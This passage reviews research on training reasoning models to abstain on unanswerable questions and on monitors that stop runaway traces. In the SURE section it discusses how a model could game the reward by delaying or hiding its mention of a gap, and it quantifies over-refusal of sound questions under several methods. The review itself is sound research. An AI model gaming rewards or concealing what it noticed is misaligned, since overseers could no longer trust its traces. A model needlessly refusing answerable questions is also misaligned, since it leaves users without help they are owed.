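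Other groups chose very different shares of unanswerable questions. Song, Shi and Zhao found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that 10% was enough for three of their four models. The training set in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* is 45% unsolvable, and *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* uses about 60%. These experiments differ in so many other ways that their results don't show which share is best.

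Blanket abstention earns more reward when a high share of the training questions are unanswerable. If 60% are unanswerable, a model that always abstains is right 60% of the time, while one that answers everything is right at most 40% of the time. GRPO reduces this problem because it compares rollouts on the same question, so abstaining on an answerable question still scores lower than a correct answer. This doesn't help on answerable questions that the model never solves.

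### What to pay for abstaining

The simplest reward gives the same score for abstaining as for a correct answer, but then a bare "I don't know" scores as high as a useful explanation. Liang and colleagues instead give 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if the model correctly identifies the problem. In one of their examples, the model is given cos(arctan(x)) = x and has to find x² + y. The equation determines x, so the model gets the full 1 for requesting the value of y but only 0.3 for requesting more information about x.

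After training, the model identified what was wrong in 55.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 0.6%. Much of this gain came from learning the expected form of reply, since the untrained model reached 44.4% with five worked examples in its prompt. The extra reward made a modest difference, as the model still reached 50.2% when trained without it. When trained without the initial example replies, the model reached only 8.5%, which suggests that it learned to explain what is missing mostly by imitation.

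Another option is to vary the reward for abstaining with the model's success rate. *TIAR* sets this reward to 1 − 2p, where p is the share of attempted answers that are right. An unanswerable question has no right answer, so p is 0 and the model gets the full reward of 1 for abstaining, without anyone having to label the question. But p is also 0 for an answerable question that is too hard for the model, so this reward can't teach the model to tell the two apart.

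*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adds a special token that the model can emit at any point to end its reasoning trace and earn a fixed reward between 0 and 1. A higher reward makes the model quit more often. With a reward of 0.2, and ignoring the other reward terms, the model should quit when its chance of success falls below 20%. This could save many tokens, but it treats flawed and difficult questions alike.

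Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, don't pay for abstention at all. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess with a 2% chance of being right earns −0.96 on average if the model claims to be certain, and slightly more than 0 if it states a confidence of 2%. On an unanswerable question every answer earns −q², so less confident rollouts earn more. GRPO can therefore learn from the question even though no answer is acceptable, which it can't do with an ordinary correctness reward.

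They tested this on factual questions after removing none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. The model's average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained on correctness alone, and their accuracy was almost the same. However, an invented answer marked "2% confident" helps the user less than a request for the missing fact.

### What to charge for abstaining wrongly

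In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues work out how a charge for false abstention should affect a model's decision. Suppose the model thinks there is a probability u that a question has no answer, and would solve it with probability s if it does have one. Correct answers and correct abstentions earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and a false abstention costs c. The average rewards are

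answering: (1 − u)s

abstaining: u − (1 − u)c

so abstaining pays when

u > (s + c) / (1 + s + c).

The table gives this threshold for a weak solver and a strong one.

| Charge for false abstention | Threshold if s = 0.1 | Threshold if s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 58% |
| 1 | 52% | 66% |
| 2 | 68% | 74% |

Without a penalty for abstaining, a model that solves only 10% of well-posed problems should abstain whenever it sees more than a 9% chance that the problem is flawed. A stronger solver gives up more correct answers by abstaining, so the penalty changes its decision less.

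Liang and colleagues tested three charges on their small model.

| Charge | Abstention rate | False abstention | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| 0.5 | 63.9% | 22.8% | 57.1% |
| 1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |

Even a small penalty prevented much of the damage to performance on well-posed questions. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 seems to have improved both kinds of abstention. The formula doesn't predict this improvement, which may be chance variation between training runs.

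Peng and colleagues chose a penalty of 0.5. In short training runs with Qwen3-4B, raising it to 2 lowered the share of unsolvable problems the model detected from 75.8% to 69.4%, while accuracy on solvable problems rose by only 0.9 points. In longer runs, a penalty of 0.5 raised accuracy on solvable problems from 60.6% to 62.6% compared with no penalty, but lowered detection from 84.8% to 81.5%. If both kinds of error matter equally, the 0.5 penalty is worthwhile when fewer than about 38% of the questions a service receives are unsolvable, which is probably true of most services.

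If the training set has no unsolvable problems, adding a penalty can make a model much worse at detecting them, because it never sees a case where "unsolvable" is the right answer. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on such a set, the penalty cut the detection rate from 68.8% to 4.2%.

### Separating flawed problems from hard ones

Peng and colleagues' full method, UnsolvableRL, teaches the model two ways to decline. It should reply "unsolvable" when a problem contradicts itself or has no solution, and "beyond my capabilities" when the problem is sound but too hard. The first reply earns 1 on an unsolvable problem and costs 0.5 on a solvable one. The second earns

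λ(τ − β),

where β is the share of rollouts on that problem that are correct, τ is a target and λ is a constant. If 3 of 12 rollouts are correct and τ is 0.4, admitting defeat earns 0.15λ. If 9 are correct, it costs 0.35λ. The target rises to 1 during training, because the model would otherwise stop admitting defeat as it improved.

The training set has 637 problems, mostly puzzles such as solving a maze or finding a route that visits every point on a graph once. A program checks whether each puzzle has a solution. The rest are AIME problems, and a language model added a contradiction to some of them. None of the problems tests missing premises directly, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the model explains what is wrong.

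After retraining, Qwen3-4B detected 87.5% of the unsolvable problems, up from 38.8%, and its accuracy on solvable ones rose from 43.4% to 69.4%. The gain in accuracy came mainly from practice at the puzzles. On AIME problems, which are closer to the questions that cause runaway traces, accuracy rose only from 67.9% to 69.6%, and the model still missed about 60% of the contradictions.

Detection rates can also be misleading. The 1.7-billion-parameter model detected 95.2% of the unsolvable easy mazes but solved none of the solvable ones, so it may have been calling nearly every maze unsolvable. The published tables don't show whether it was, because they combine false "unsolvable" replies with other wrong answers.

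Training the model to admit defeat was less successful. The 4-billion-parameter model admitted defeat on 26.8% of one set of graph problems but never on the AIME problems, although it failed about 30% of the solvable AIME problems. Separate rewards give a model a reason to distinguish flawed problems from hard ones, but in this experiment the model didn't learn to do so in mathematics.

### Rewarding the trace as well as the reply

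A reward for the final reply alone doesn't penalise a model for finding the gap in its tenth sentence and writing another thirty before it abstains. In September 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues proposed a reward that does, called SURE, for "sufficiency-aware reasoning efficiency". A model judge reads the trace one sentence at a time and finds the first sentence that mentions missing information. If this is sentence k of n, the reward is

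r = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n,

where accuracy is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. If the judge finds no mention of a gap, the last term is 0. The table works through five replies to an unanswerable question.

| Final reply | Sentences (n) | First mention of the gap (k) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 40 | 10 | 0.625 |
| Abstains | 12 | 10 | 0.917 |
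| Abstains | 40 | 38 | 0.975 |
| Guesses | 40 | 10 | 0.125 |
| Guesses | 40 | Never | 0.5 |

Stopping two sentences after finding the gap raises the reward from 0.625 to 0.917, as intended. But a model can get an even higher reward by writing 40 sentences and not mentioning the gap until the 38th. The judge reads only the first 1,000 tokens to save compute, so a model that first mentions the gap after that point receives no penalty.

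The last two rows suggest another problem, because a model that guesses earns more if its trace never mentions the gap. If every rollout on a question ends in a guess, training favours traces that hide or overlook the gap, which could make traces less useful for finding out what a model has noticed. The same reward term can also penalise a model for wrongly suspecting a gap in a sound question, even if it then checks and solves the problem.

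Tsvilodub and colleagues checked whether their models had learned to delay k. In the three 4-billion-parameter models they trained, the first mention stayed in about the same place while the traces got shorter. In an 8-billion-parameter model, it moved earlier. The models therefore didn't exploit this loophole, but the runs lasted only 50 to 200 steps, and longer training would make that more likely.

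The researchers compared SURE with two simpler rewards, one based on accuracy alone and one that also subtracted 0.0001 for each token beyond the first 200 (512 for the larger model). The results are averages for the four models.

| Training | Trace on unanswerable questions | Trace on answerable questions | Change in answering accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −0.02 |
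| SURE | 591 | 689 | −0.03 |
| Accuracy and length penalty | 243 | 275 | −0.09 |

The length penalty saved the most tokens but also reduced accuracy the most, as expected, because it penalizes useful reasoning as well as pointless repetition. SURE roughly halved the length of the traces on unanswerable questions and lost about as little accuracy as the accuracy-only reward.

SURE-trained models also still wrote more when a prompt called the task very important. On unanswerable questions, the smaller models added 354 tokens after SURE training, compared with 103 after training with the length penalty. Tsvilodub and colleagues consider this flexibility useful, but it's less clearly useful when a question has no answer, and the smaller SURE-trained models added only 134 tokens on answerable questions.

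The paper gives two figures for the gain in abstention. The abstract gives 14.7% for SURE, while the results section gives 0.175 directly after a sentence about all three rewards. Most likely, SURE raised the abstention rate by 14.7 percentage points, and 17.5 points is the average for the three rewards. The two simpler rewards would then have raised it by an average of about 19 points, which fits the AbstentionBench results, where both led to more abstention than SURE did.

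| Training | Subjective and false-premise questions: abstention | Other unanswerable questions: abstention | Other answerable questions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 69% | 72% |
| SURE | 61% | 77% | 72% |
| Accuracy only | 73% | 85% | 69% |
| Accuracy and length penalty | 73% | 84% | 64% |

SURE's advantage is therefore that it shortens traces with little loss of accuracy. If the only aim is more abstention, the accuracy-only reward works better and needs no judge to read the trace.

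SURE has no separate penalty for abstaining on answerable questions. In another test, the SURE-trained Qwen model wrongly abstained on 18.4% of answerable questions. The paper doesn't report the rate before training, so it is unclear how much of this SURE caused.

In a table labelled as GSM8K results, Qwen's accuracy is 95.4% after 20 steps of SURE training but 76.2% after 200. The second figure may be an average that includes the harder AbstentionBench questions. If it isn't, longer training reduced accuracy far more than the overall loss of 0.03 suggests.

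### Judging before solving

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (May 2026) presents a stricter method, Judge-Then-Solve. The model must begin its trace by listing what the question provides, checking whether anything is missing, and labeling the question answerable or unanswerable. If the label is "unanswerable", the model must end the trace immediately and explain why.

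In one example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices, and the question is how many slices remain. The model writes that the problem is unanswerable because it never gives the total number of slices, then stops. A model that kept going might well assume 12 slices, the smallest number divisible by both 3 and 4, and answer 3.

Gu and colleagues first trained two models to imitate 1,091 examples in this format, then used GRPO with a reward made up of four parts:

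- The format part is 1 if the trace follows the required structure.
- The consistency part is 1 if the final reply matches the verdict.
- The task part is 1 for a correct answer or abstention, −1 for a false abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. It applies only if the model has earned the first two parts.
- The length part adds or subtracts at most 0.1, and only when the model fails.

The length part of the reward uses a relative length L, which is 0 for the shortest failure in a batch and 1 for the longest. Failing to abstain on an unanswerable question earns 0.2 × (0.5 − L), so three such failures of 500, 1,000 and 2,500 tokens in a batch earn +0.1, +0.05 and −0.1. The signs are reversed for answerable questions, which gives the model a small incentive to work longer on sound problems it gets wrong.

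Leaving out the length part, these are the total rewards for a correctly formatted response.

| Question | Verdict | Final reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | Unanswerable | Abstains | 3 |
| Unanswerable | Answerable | Guesses | 2 |
| Unanswerable | Answerable | Finds the gap later and abstains | 1 |
| Answerable | Answerable | Correct answer | 3 |
| Answerable | Answerable | Wrong answer | 2 |
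| Answerable | Unanswerable | Abstains | 1 |

The third row shows a serious weakness in the reward. A model that starts solving, finds the fault and reports it gets a lower reward than one that ignores the fault and guesses, because the first model's reply contradicts its earlier verdict. The reward therefore discourages a model from revising its verdict when it has good reason to.

This matters because some faults, like the one in the blackboard problem, appear only after a lot of work. Peng and colleagues give another example, a problem about the largest four-digit number N that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1. Dividing N by 1,000 gives a quotient Q and a remainder R, and the altered problem adds the false condition that N and Q + R leave the same remainder when divided by 7. DeepSeek-V3.2 had to work out that N is 5694 before it could find that the remainders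 are 3 and 6. The question looks sound at first, so an early verdict would probably be "answerable".

A model could do this work before giving its verdict, since the format doesn't limit the length of the check. But the printed examples contain only a sentence or two of checking, and a model trained on examples like these will probably check briefly too.

### What Judge-Then-Solve gains and loses

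The next table compares Judge-Then-Solve with the plain reward, which uses only the task part, and with prompting the untrained model to check for missing information first. Lengths are in tokens.

| Model and method | Abstention rate | Length on unanswerable questions | False abstention | Length on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B distilled from R1, untrained | 18.6% | 2,606 | 0% | 1,687 |
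| With the prompt | 52.7% | 715 | 0.4% | 1,047 |
| With the plain reward | 52.7% | 1,765 | 0.6% | 1,770 |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 349 | 7.6% | 845 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, untrained | 21.1% | 2,839 | 0% | 2,659 |
| With the prompt | 65.8% | 960 | 1.2% | 1,440 |
| With the plain reward | 63.6% | 1,200 | 1.0% | 1,694 |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4% | 343 | 5.3% | 810 |

Judge-Then-Solve led to the most abstention and by far the shortest responses. It worked much better for the distilled model than for Qwen3, whose abstention rate was only 6.6 points higher after training than with the prompt alone.

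Requiring an early verdict may have made Qwen3 worse at detecting faults. When Gu and colleagues gave it example-based training and the length reward but didn't require a verdict first, it detected 78.0% of the faults, compared with 72.9% under Judge-Then-Solve. The distilled model did better under Judge-Then-Solve, detecting 88.7% of the faults, compared with 67.9% when no early verdict was required.

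Even a low false abstention rate can mean many wrong refusals, because sound questions usually far outnumber faulty ones. If 50 of every 1,000 questions were unanswerable, Judge-Then-Solve would make the distilled model abstain correctly on about 18 more of them than the plain reward would, but also refuse about 66 more sound questions. Qwen3 would abstain correctly on about 4 more and refuse 41 more sound questions. Gu and colleagues argue that in medicine an unsupported answer can do more harm than a refusal. That may justify the extra refusals for questions about drug doses, but probably not for homework help.

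The loss of accuracy may also be larger than reported. The correct rate fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for the distilled model and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen3, but the paper's description of the scoring suggests that these rates exclude abstentions. An intermediate version of Qwen3 answered 76.8% of the sound questions and had a correct rate of 89.0%, which would be impossible if the rate covered all questions. If the final models' rates also exclude abstentions, the distilled model correctly answered about 80% of all sound questions, and Qwen3 about 88%.

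Gu and colleagues also checked whether training on missing premises hurts performance on hard problems that have all their premises. They used 450 olympiad problems, with eight attempts at each. After training with the plain reward, Qwen3 solved two more problems than before and the distilled model solved five more. Gains this small could be chance, but there was no sign of harm, and Qwen3's average response shrank from 44,000 tokens to 34,800. They didn't report this test for Judge-Then-Solve, which carries a greater risk of giving up too soon.

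### Whether rewarding abstention is enough to shorten traces

The plain reward cut the length of responses to unanswerable questions by 32% for the distilled model and 58% for Qwen3. The similar accuracy-only reward that Tsvilodub and colleagues used cut traces by only 7%.

The plain reward probably did not include an incentive to be brief. An appendix by Gu and colleagues describes one worth up to 0.1, but the main text defines the reward without it, and another table lists a version with a length term separately.

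One reason for the difference is that the models had different amounts left to learn. The models that Gu and colleagues trained rarely abstained at first, and their abstention rates rose by 34 and 43 points, while the accuracy-only models probably gained about 19 points. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because the distilled model's responses shrank by about 25 tokens for each point of added abstention and Qwen3's by 39, compared with about 5 in the accuracy-only runs.

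Tsvilodub and colleagues' prompt included an instruction to stop early, which probably explains much of the rest, since their models' traces were less than half as long before training began. A reward for the final reply also provides no further training signal once every rollout on a question abstains, even if some take five times as long as others. SURE still distinguishes between those rollouts, which may be why it could shorten traces that the accuracy-only reward left almost unchanged.

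Other results suggest that the type of fault matters. During reinforcement learning in *Abstain-R1*, which used no length term, average response length rose slightly and then fell steadily. Under UnsolvableRL, responses became longer. A model can stop as soon as it detects that a number is missing, but it has to rule out every path to show that a maze has no exit, so longer traces may be the right result for some unsolvable problems.

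### How the methods compare

The figures below come from different questions and different models, so they show what each method changed rather than which one is best.

| Method and model | Abstention rate | Length on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURE, four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters | Up 14.7 points | 1,261 → 591 | Down 3 points |
| Judge-Then-Solve, distilled Qwen-14B | 18.6% → 88.5% | 2,606 → 349 | Down at least 5 points |
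| Judge-Then-Solve, Qwen3-30B | 21.1% → 72.4% | 2,839 → 343 | Down at least 4 points |
| UnsolvableRL, Qwen3-4B | 38.8% → 87.5% | Longer on all problems | Up 26 points, mainly on puzzles |

UnsolvableRL has the clearest test of transfer to new tasks, and the ability to detect unsolvable problems seems to carry over only partly. On sliding-tile puzzles, which weren't in the training set, Qwen3-4B's detection of unsolvable cases rose from 0% to 15.8%. On logic puzzles about who lives in which house, detection rose from 69% to 87%, although the model solved fewer than 9% of the solvable ones.

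Liang and colleagues also tested their model on two unfamiliar question sets. Abstention rose from 30.0% to 40.1% on one and from 82.3% to 91.4% on the other, much less than the 59-point rise on questions like those in training. Gu and colleagues trained mainly on mathematics and also tested history, science and medical questions, but their main results combine these with mathematics questions. SURE kept its accuracy on five other sets of reasoning questions, but its abstention tests used the same two benchmarks as its training.

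All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and most of the main results come from a single training run. A larger model might find faults more easily, or be better at exploiting a reward such as SURE's.

The results also depend on model judges, except on the puzzles that a program can check. Tsvilodub and colleagues used the same judge to reward their models and to test them, so some of the improvement could come from learning what that judge accepts. Liang and colleagues reduced this risk by using a strict 3-billion-parameter judge during training and a stronger one, OpenAI's o4-mini, for the final test.

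## Stopping a trace at run time without abandoning hard questions

A developer who can't retrain a model can still stop its traces at run time. But a trace on an unanswerable question can look like one on a hard question. A model may need thousands of tokens to solve a hard competition problem, and stopping it early would keep it from reaching the answer.

Running out of tokens is weak evidence that a question is faulty. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) gave 200 answerable AIME problems to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, and it left 43.5% of its traces unfinished at 10,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues found that the same model left 53.9% unfinished at that limit on altered competition problems that have no answer.

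If 50 of every 1,000 questions are unanswerable and both rates hold, about 27 unfinished traces would come from unanswerable questions and 413 from sound ones. A service that treated every unfinished trace as a sign of missing information would therefore usually be wrong. These figures are rough because the two tests used different problems and prompts.

### When more tokens are worth buying

A simple rule is to continue while the expected gain exceeds the cost. If the next n tokens have a probability p of producing a correct answer, a correct answer is worth V, and each token costs c, the model should continue while

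p × V > c × n.

At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 5,000 more tokens cost 5 cents. If a correct answer is worth $1, the extra tokens are worth buying when p, the chance that they lead to a correct answer, is above 5%. The table splits p into the chance that the question is sound and the chance of solving it if it is sound.

| State of the trace | Question is sound | Solved in the next 5,000 tokens, if sound | Expected gain | Decision |
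|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem, making progress | 98% | 10% | 9.8 cents | Continue |
| A number seems to be missing | 10% | 40% | 4.0 cents | Stop |
| Hard problem, stuck | 98% | 3% | 2.9 cents | Stop |

The rule stops the second and third traces, but it doesn't determine what to tell the user. Under the same rule, a long run can make sense for a famous conjecture. If a proof is worth $1 million, even a 0.001% chance of finding it in the next 5,000 tokens is worth $10.

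Looking only one block ahead can end a trace too soon. Suppose the next 5,000 tokens have no chance of success but the 5,000 after them have a 20% chance. The first block looks like a waste on its own, but the two together cost 10 cents for an expected gain of 20 cents.

*Knowing When to Quit* avoids this by estimating the chance that the answer will be right if the model is allowed to finish, however long that takes. The model stops when that chance falls below r, the value of handing the question to a person or a stronger model, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. With perfect estimates, this rule provably never does worse on average than always letting the model finish.

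The rule can still stop a trace too early, because it doesn't account for the option of stopping later. Suppose r is 0.5 and a little more work will show the chance of success to be either 0.9 or 0.05, with equal probability. The average is 0.475, which is below r, so the rule stops. Continuing, then stopping only if the chance turns out to be 0.05, would earn an average of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, before the deduction for the extra tokens. This matters most for hard problems, where one idea can greatly change the chance of success.

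In practice, a small neural network estimates the chance of success from the model's hidden activations. On olympiad problems, a Qwen2.5 model normally got 43% right. When the rule abandoned 90% of its attempts, 91% of the rest were right, but only about 9% of all the problems got a correct answer. A service should therefore consider how many correct answers it loses, as well as the accuracy of the answers it keeps.

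### Token caps and permission to abstain

A token cap needs only a counter, and it can save many tokens. The unfinished AIME traces used 870,000 of about 1.33 million tokens, or 65%. Oladri and colleagues' figure of 43.5% understates the possible saving because it is the share of traces that were unfinished, and those were the longest. The finished traces averaged about 4,100 tokens and were right 96.5% of the time, so a cap at 4,000 would cut off many correct answers. On grade-school problems, the same model did about as well with 256 tokens of reasoning as with no cap, though it may have done some of its working in the final reply.

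A cap that suits one kind of question may not suit another. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with a cap meant to stop 5% of sound grade-school problems. The cap stopped 20.7% of the intact competition problems from Fan and colleagues' test, which need longer traces, but only 8.6% of the unanswerable problems in Sun and colleagues' set of shorter word problems.

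Forcing a final answer at the cap encourages the model to guess, and some models, such as the distilled Llama that Kirichenko and colleagues tested, may keep reasoning anyway.

A system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions, is almost as easy to add. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote one that describes when a model should not answer directly. The prompt raised abstention in both reasoning and non-reasoning models with little loss of precision, but they doubt it fixes the underlying weakness.

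Prompting a model about its confidence seems to do little. When Xie and colleagues told models to answer only if confident and otherwise to say "I am not sure", abstention fell from 6.8% to 5.4% on school problems with a missing number, and from 1.1% to 0.5% on damaged competition problems. A model that has invented a number and then done the arithmetic correctly may well be confident, so asking about confidence doesn't direct it to check for missing information. A prompt can instead ask the model to judge first whether the question is answerable. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* has a model begin its trace this way.

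Prompts seem even less effective at getting a model to report that a well-posed problem is too hard. In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) invited four reasoning models to report when they could not solve a difficult competition problem and to offer an outline instead. None did so on any problem it got wrong.

### Stopping when the answer settles

Early-exit methods target well-posed questions that a model has already solved but keeps checking. Dynasor-CoT prompts the model for a trial answer at intervals and stops when the same answer comes up three times in a row. DEER also prompts for trial answers, but stops when the model gives one with high confidence. Both need software that can interrupt a trace, insert text and resume, and DEER also needs token probabilities.

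Liu and colleagues tested both methods on unanswerable questions, where "I don't know" counts as an answer that can settle. They also tested their own method, which uses the probe they trained to tell answerable from unanswerable questions. Every run, including those with no intervention, used a prompt that permits "I don't know". These are the results on SUM for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1.

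| Method | Abstention rate | Tokens, unanswerable | Accuracy, answerable | Tokens, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 16.9% | 5,088 | 62.0% | 3,446 |
| Dynasor-CoT | 35.9% | 3,084 | 55.3% | 2,619 |
| DEER | 24.3% | 4,339 | 60.9% | 2,675 |
| Probe and instruction | 60.9% | 2,419 | 60.9% | 3,151 |

Each half of the test had 284 questions. Dynasor-CoT gained 54 correct abstentions but lost 19 correct answers, while the probe method gained 125 and lost 3. A likely reason for Dynasor-CoT's losses is that a model working on a hard problem can repeat a wrong trial answer several times before correcting it, so agreement between trial answers a few sentences apart is weak evidence that the last one is right.

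Dynasor-CoT sometimes saves more tokens than the probe method. With Qwen3-14B, it cut responses to unanswerable questions from 3,713 tokens to 1,375, while the probe method cut them to 2,311. But Liu and colleagues found that early exits increased the share of invented answers, because a model that has to stop without guidance often guesses.

### Warning the model when a probe finds a fault

Liu and colleagues use a probe at natural breaks in the trace, such as before the word "wait", to estimate the probability that the question is unanswerable. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software inserts a warning that the question may lack information, with instructions to make no assumptions and to stop and reply "I don't know" if the reasoning depends on a missing value. The method also includes an early exit.

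The instruction increased abstention more than the early exit did. Without the early exit, the distilled Llama still abstained on 43.3% of the unanswerable problems. Without the instruction, it abstained on only 26.1%, and invented answers rose from 27.8% with no intervention to 33.4%, because stopping early turned some endless traces into guesses.

With the full method, the distilled Llama gave the right reason for abstaining on 53.2% of the unanswerable problems, or about seven in eight of those on which it abstained. Across the five models, the change in accuracy on answerable competition problems ranged from a gain of 0.7 percentage points to a loss of 2.5. The losses may be small partly because a false alarm only triggers a warning, and the model can still continue if it finds nothing missing.

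Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model as a service seldom give. Liu and colleagues also tried a method that works without this access, inserting the instruction whenever a trial answer was "I don't know". With the distilled Llama, this method gave 53.1% abstention and 58.1% accuracy, both a little worse than the probe. With the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen, it gave only 41.6% abstention, compared with 73.9% for the probe.

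The probe's larger weakness is that it is less reliable on new kinds of questions. Xie and colleagues applied the same probing method to two 14-billion-parameter models and set the threshold using grade-school problems. On the competition problems and a set of university and high-school mathematics, the probe wrongly flagged 31% to 41% of the sound questions. They stopped the trace as soon as the probe flagged a question, so every false alarm ended an attempt. Liu and colleagues used different thresholds for their two test sets, which suggests that each new service would have to set its own.

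### Counting phrases about missing information

Xie and colleagues' own method needs only the text of the trace. They compared traces on 200 school problems with traces on the same problems stripped of everything before the final question. They used the differences to choose 102 phrases, such as "missing information", "cannot determine" and "forgot include" (the software drops small words before matching). More than half concern insufficient information. They left out "wait" and "maybe", which are also common in traces on hard problems.

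Their first rule checks whether these phrases come faster than they do on sound questions. If the gaps between phrases in sound traces have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a new trace has N phrases in its first t tokens, the score is

Z = (N − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³).

Suppose μ and σ are both 200 tokens. A sound trace should then have about 5 phrases by token 1,000. If a new trace has 12, Z = (12 − 5)/√5 ≈ 3.1. With four checks and a target of 5% false stops overall, the threshold is about 2.2, so the trace stops. With 9 phrases, the score would be 1.8 and the trace would continue.

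The second rule requires fewer assumptions. It records the highest density of phrases in each of, say, 200 sound traces and uses the 191st smallest value as the limit. If the next sound question comes from the same source, its highest density is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the order, so the chance that it exceeds the limit is at most 10/201, or about 5%. Neither rule needs examples of faulty questions to set its limit, which helps because nobody can list all the ways users will leave something out.

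The guarantee no longer holds when the questions change, so it matters how the rules perform on questions from a different source. Xie and colleagues set every rule on grade-school problems and then tested it on Fan and colleagues' competition problems. The last two columns show what the average rates for the 12 models would give on 1,000 questions, 50 of them faulty.

| Stopping signal | Damaged problems stopped | Intact problems stopped | Faulty questions stopped | Sound questions stopped |
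|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 61.5% | 20.7% | 31 | 196 |
| DEER's confidence score | 62.3% | 16.7% | 31 | 158 |
| Phrases, first rule | 71.2% | 1.1% | 36 | 11 |
| Phrases, second rule | 73.4% | 3.2% | 37 | 30 |

This is the best evidence here that a monitor can distinguish a missing premise from a hard problem partway through a trace. Intact competition problems produce long traces but apparently few remarks about missing information. However, the test has only 52 pairs, and none of the problems is nearly as hard as a research question. On a very hard problem, a model might well write "cannot determine" many times before it finds a solution.

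The phrase rules did less well on Sun and colleagues' word problems, stopping fewer than half of the unanswerable ones. The software checked only every 250 tokens, and many traces had ended by then. These results measure how often traces were stopped, not whether the replies were good. Xie and colleagues leave the reply after a stop to the service, so their figures aren't comparable with Liu and colleagues' abstention rates.

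Xie and colleagues say the method is compatible with models that users can reach only through a company's interface. That is true only if the company returns the whole trace as the model writes it, because the method can't get a reliable count from a hidden or summarised trace.

### Predicting that the model will fail

Other monitors predict whether a particular model will get a question wrong, regardless of whether the question is answerable. Zhang and colleagues studied well-posed problems that are too hard for the model. One of their monitors compares how often confident phrases, such as "no mistake", and doubtful ones, such as "I'm stuck", appear in a trace. The other uses the model's activations at the last token of the question, before the trace begins.

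When either monitor predicts failure, the software tells the model that the question is beyond its abilities and has it write a short outline of an approach. A model judge rated these outlines less misleading than the original long responses for all four models. It also rated them more helpful for three models, but less helpful for GPT-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model.

On a mixture of four mathematics contests, the second monitor's simple classifiers separated the problems a model would solve from those it wouldn't with 97% to 99% accuracy. On grade-school problems alone, accuracy fell to between 70% and 89%, where guessing would give 50%. Classifiers trained on a set of very hard expert questions also flagged at least 90% of the failures on school and AIME problems. However, the paper gives no false alarm rate for that test, and a classifier that flagged every problem would catch 100% of the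 failures.

Zhang and colleagues report 62.7% to 93.6% fewer tokens, but only on questions the models got wrong, and using the better monitor for each model. Over all questions, with the same 4,096-token limit, the two monitors saved between 5.8% and 42.4%. The accuracy figures must come from runs with a longer limit. One model averaged 2,040 tokens under a 2,048-token limit, so nearly all its responses were cut short, yet the paper gives its accuracy as 76.9%.

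The phrase monitor is also hard to use at run time because its thresholds depend on how far through the trace the model is. For one model it worked well after only 2% of the trace, but the length of a trace isn't known until it ends. A live monitor would have to measure progress against something else, such as the token limit.

Oladri and colleagues had much less success at predicting which AIME traces would never finish. They trained probes on activations from early in the trace. Given a random pair of traces, one unfinished and one finished, the best probe, at token 150, scored the unfinished one higher only 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. Even this figure is inflated, because they chose the best of 28 layers and counted a probe that ranked traces backwards as if it had ranked them correctly. They agree that the probe is too weak to use.

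The 61% and 97% figures are hard to reconcile. Zhang and colleagues predicted whether an answer would be right, while Oladri and colleagues predicted whether the trace would end, but these two outcomes nearly coincide in the AIME data. Mixing contests of different difficulty may have made Zhang and colleagues' task easier, although a control that used only the source of each problem reached only 63% to 67%. Until someone runs both methods on the same traces, it seems safer to assume that early predictions will miss many failures, and that stopping traces because of them will abandon some problems the model would have solved.

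### Matching the reply to the signal

The user has to fix a faulty question, while a hard one may need only a stronger model or a longer run. If a failure monitor fires on the question about Kyle's book and the user is told that the problem is beyond the model's abilities, they could switch to a more expensive model, which still couldn't answer without the discount. The opposite mistake is to tell someone that a sound olympiad problem lacks information, which could send them looking for a number they don't need.

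| Method | What it needs | What it detects | Suitable reply after a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token cap | A token count | Only length | Check for a fault before replying |
| Prompt to look for gaps | Control of the prompt | Faulty questions | Ask for the missing fact |
| Dynasor-CoT | Ability to interrupt and resume | A settled answer | Give that answer |
| DEER | The same, and token probabilities | A confident answer | Give that answer |
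| Probe and instruction | Activations and the ability to insert text | Faulty questions | Ask for the missing fact |
| Xie and colleagues' phrase count | The full trace as it appears | Mostly missing information | Ask for the missing fact |
| Zhang and colleagues' phrase monitor | The full trace as it appears | Likely failure | Offer an outline or a stronger model |
| Zhang and colleagues' activation monitor | Activations before the trace begins | Likely failure | Offer an outline or a stronger model |

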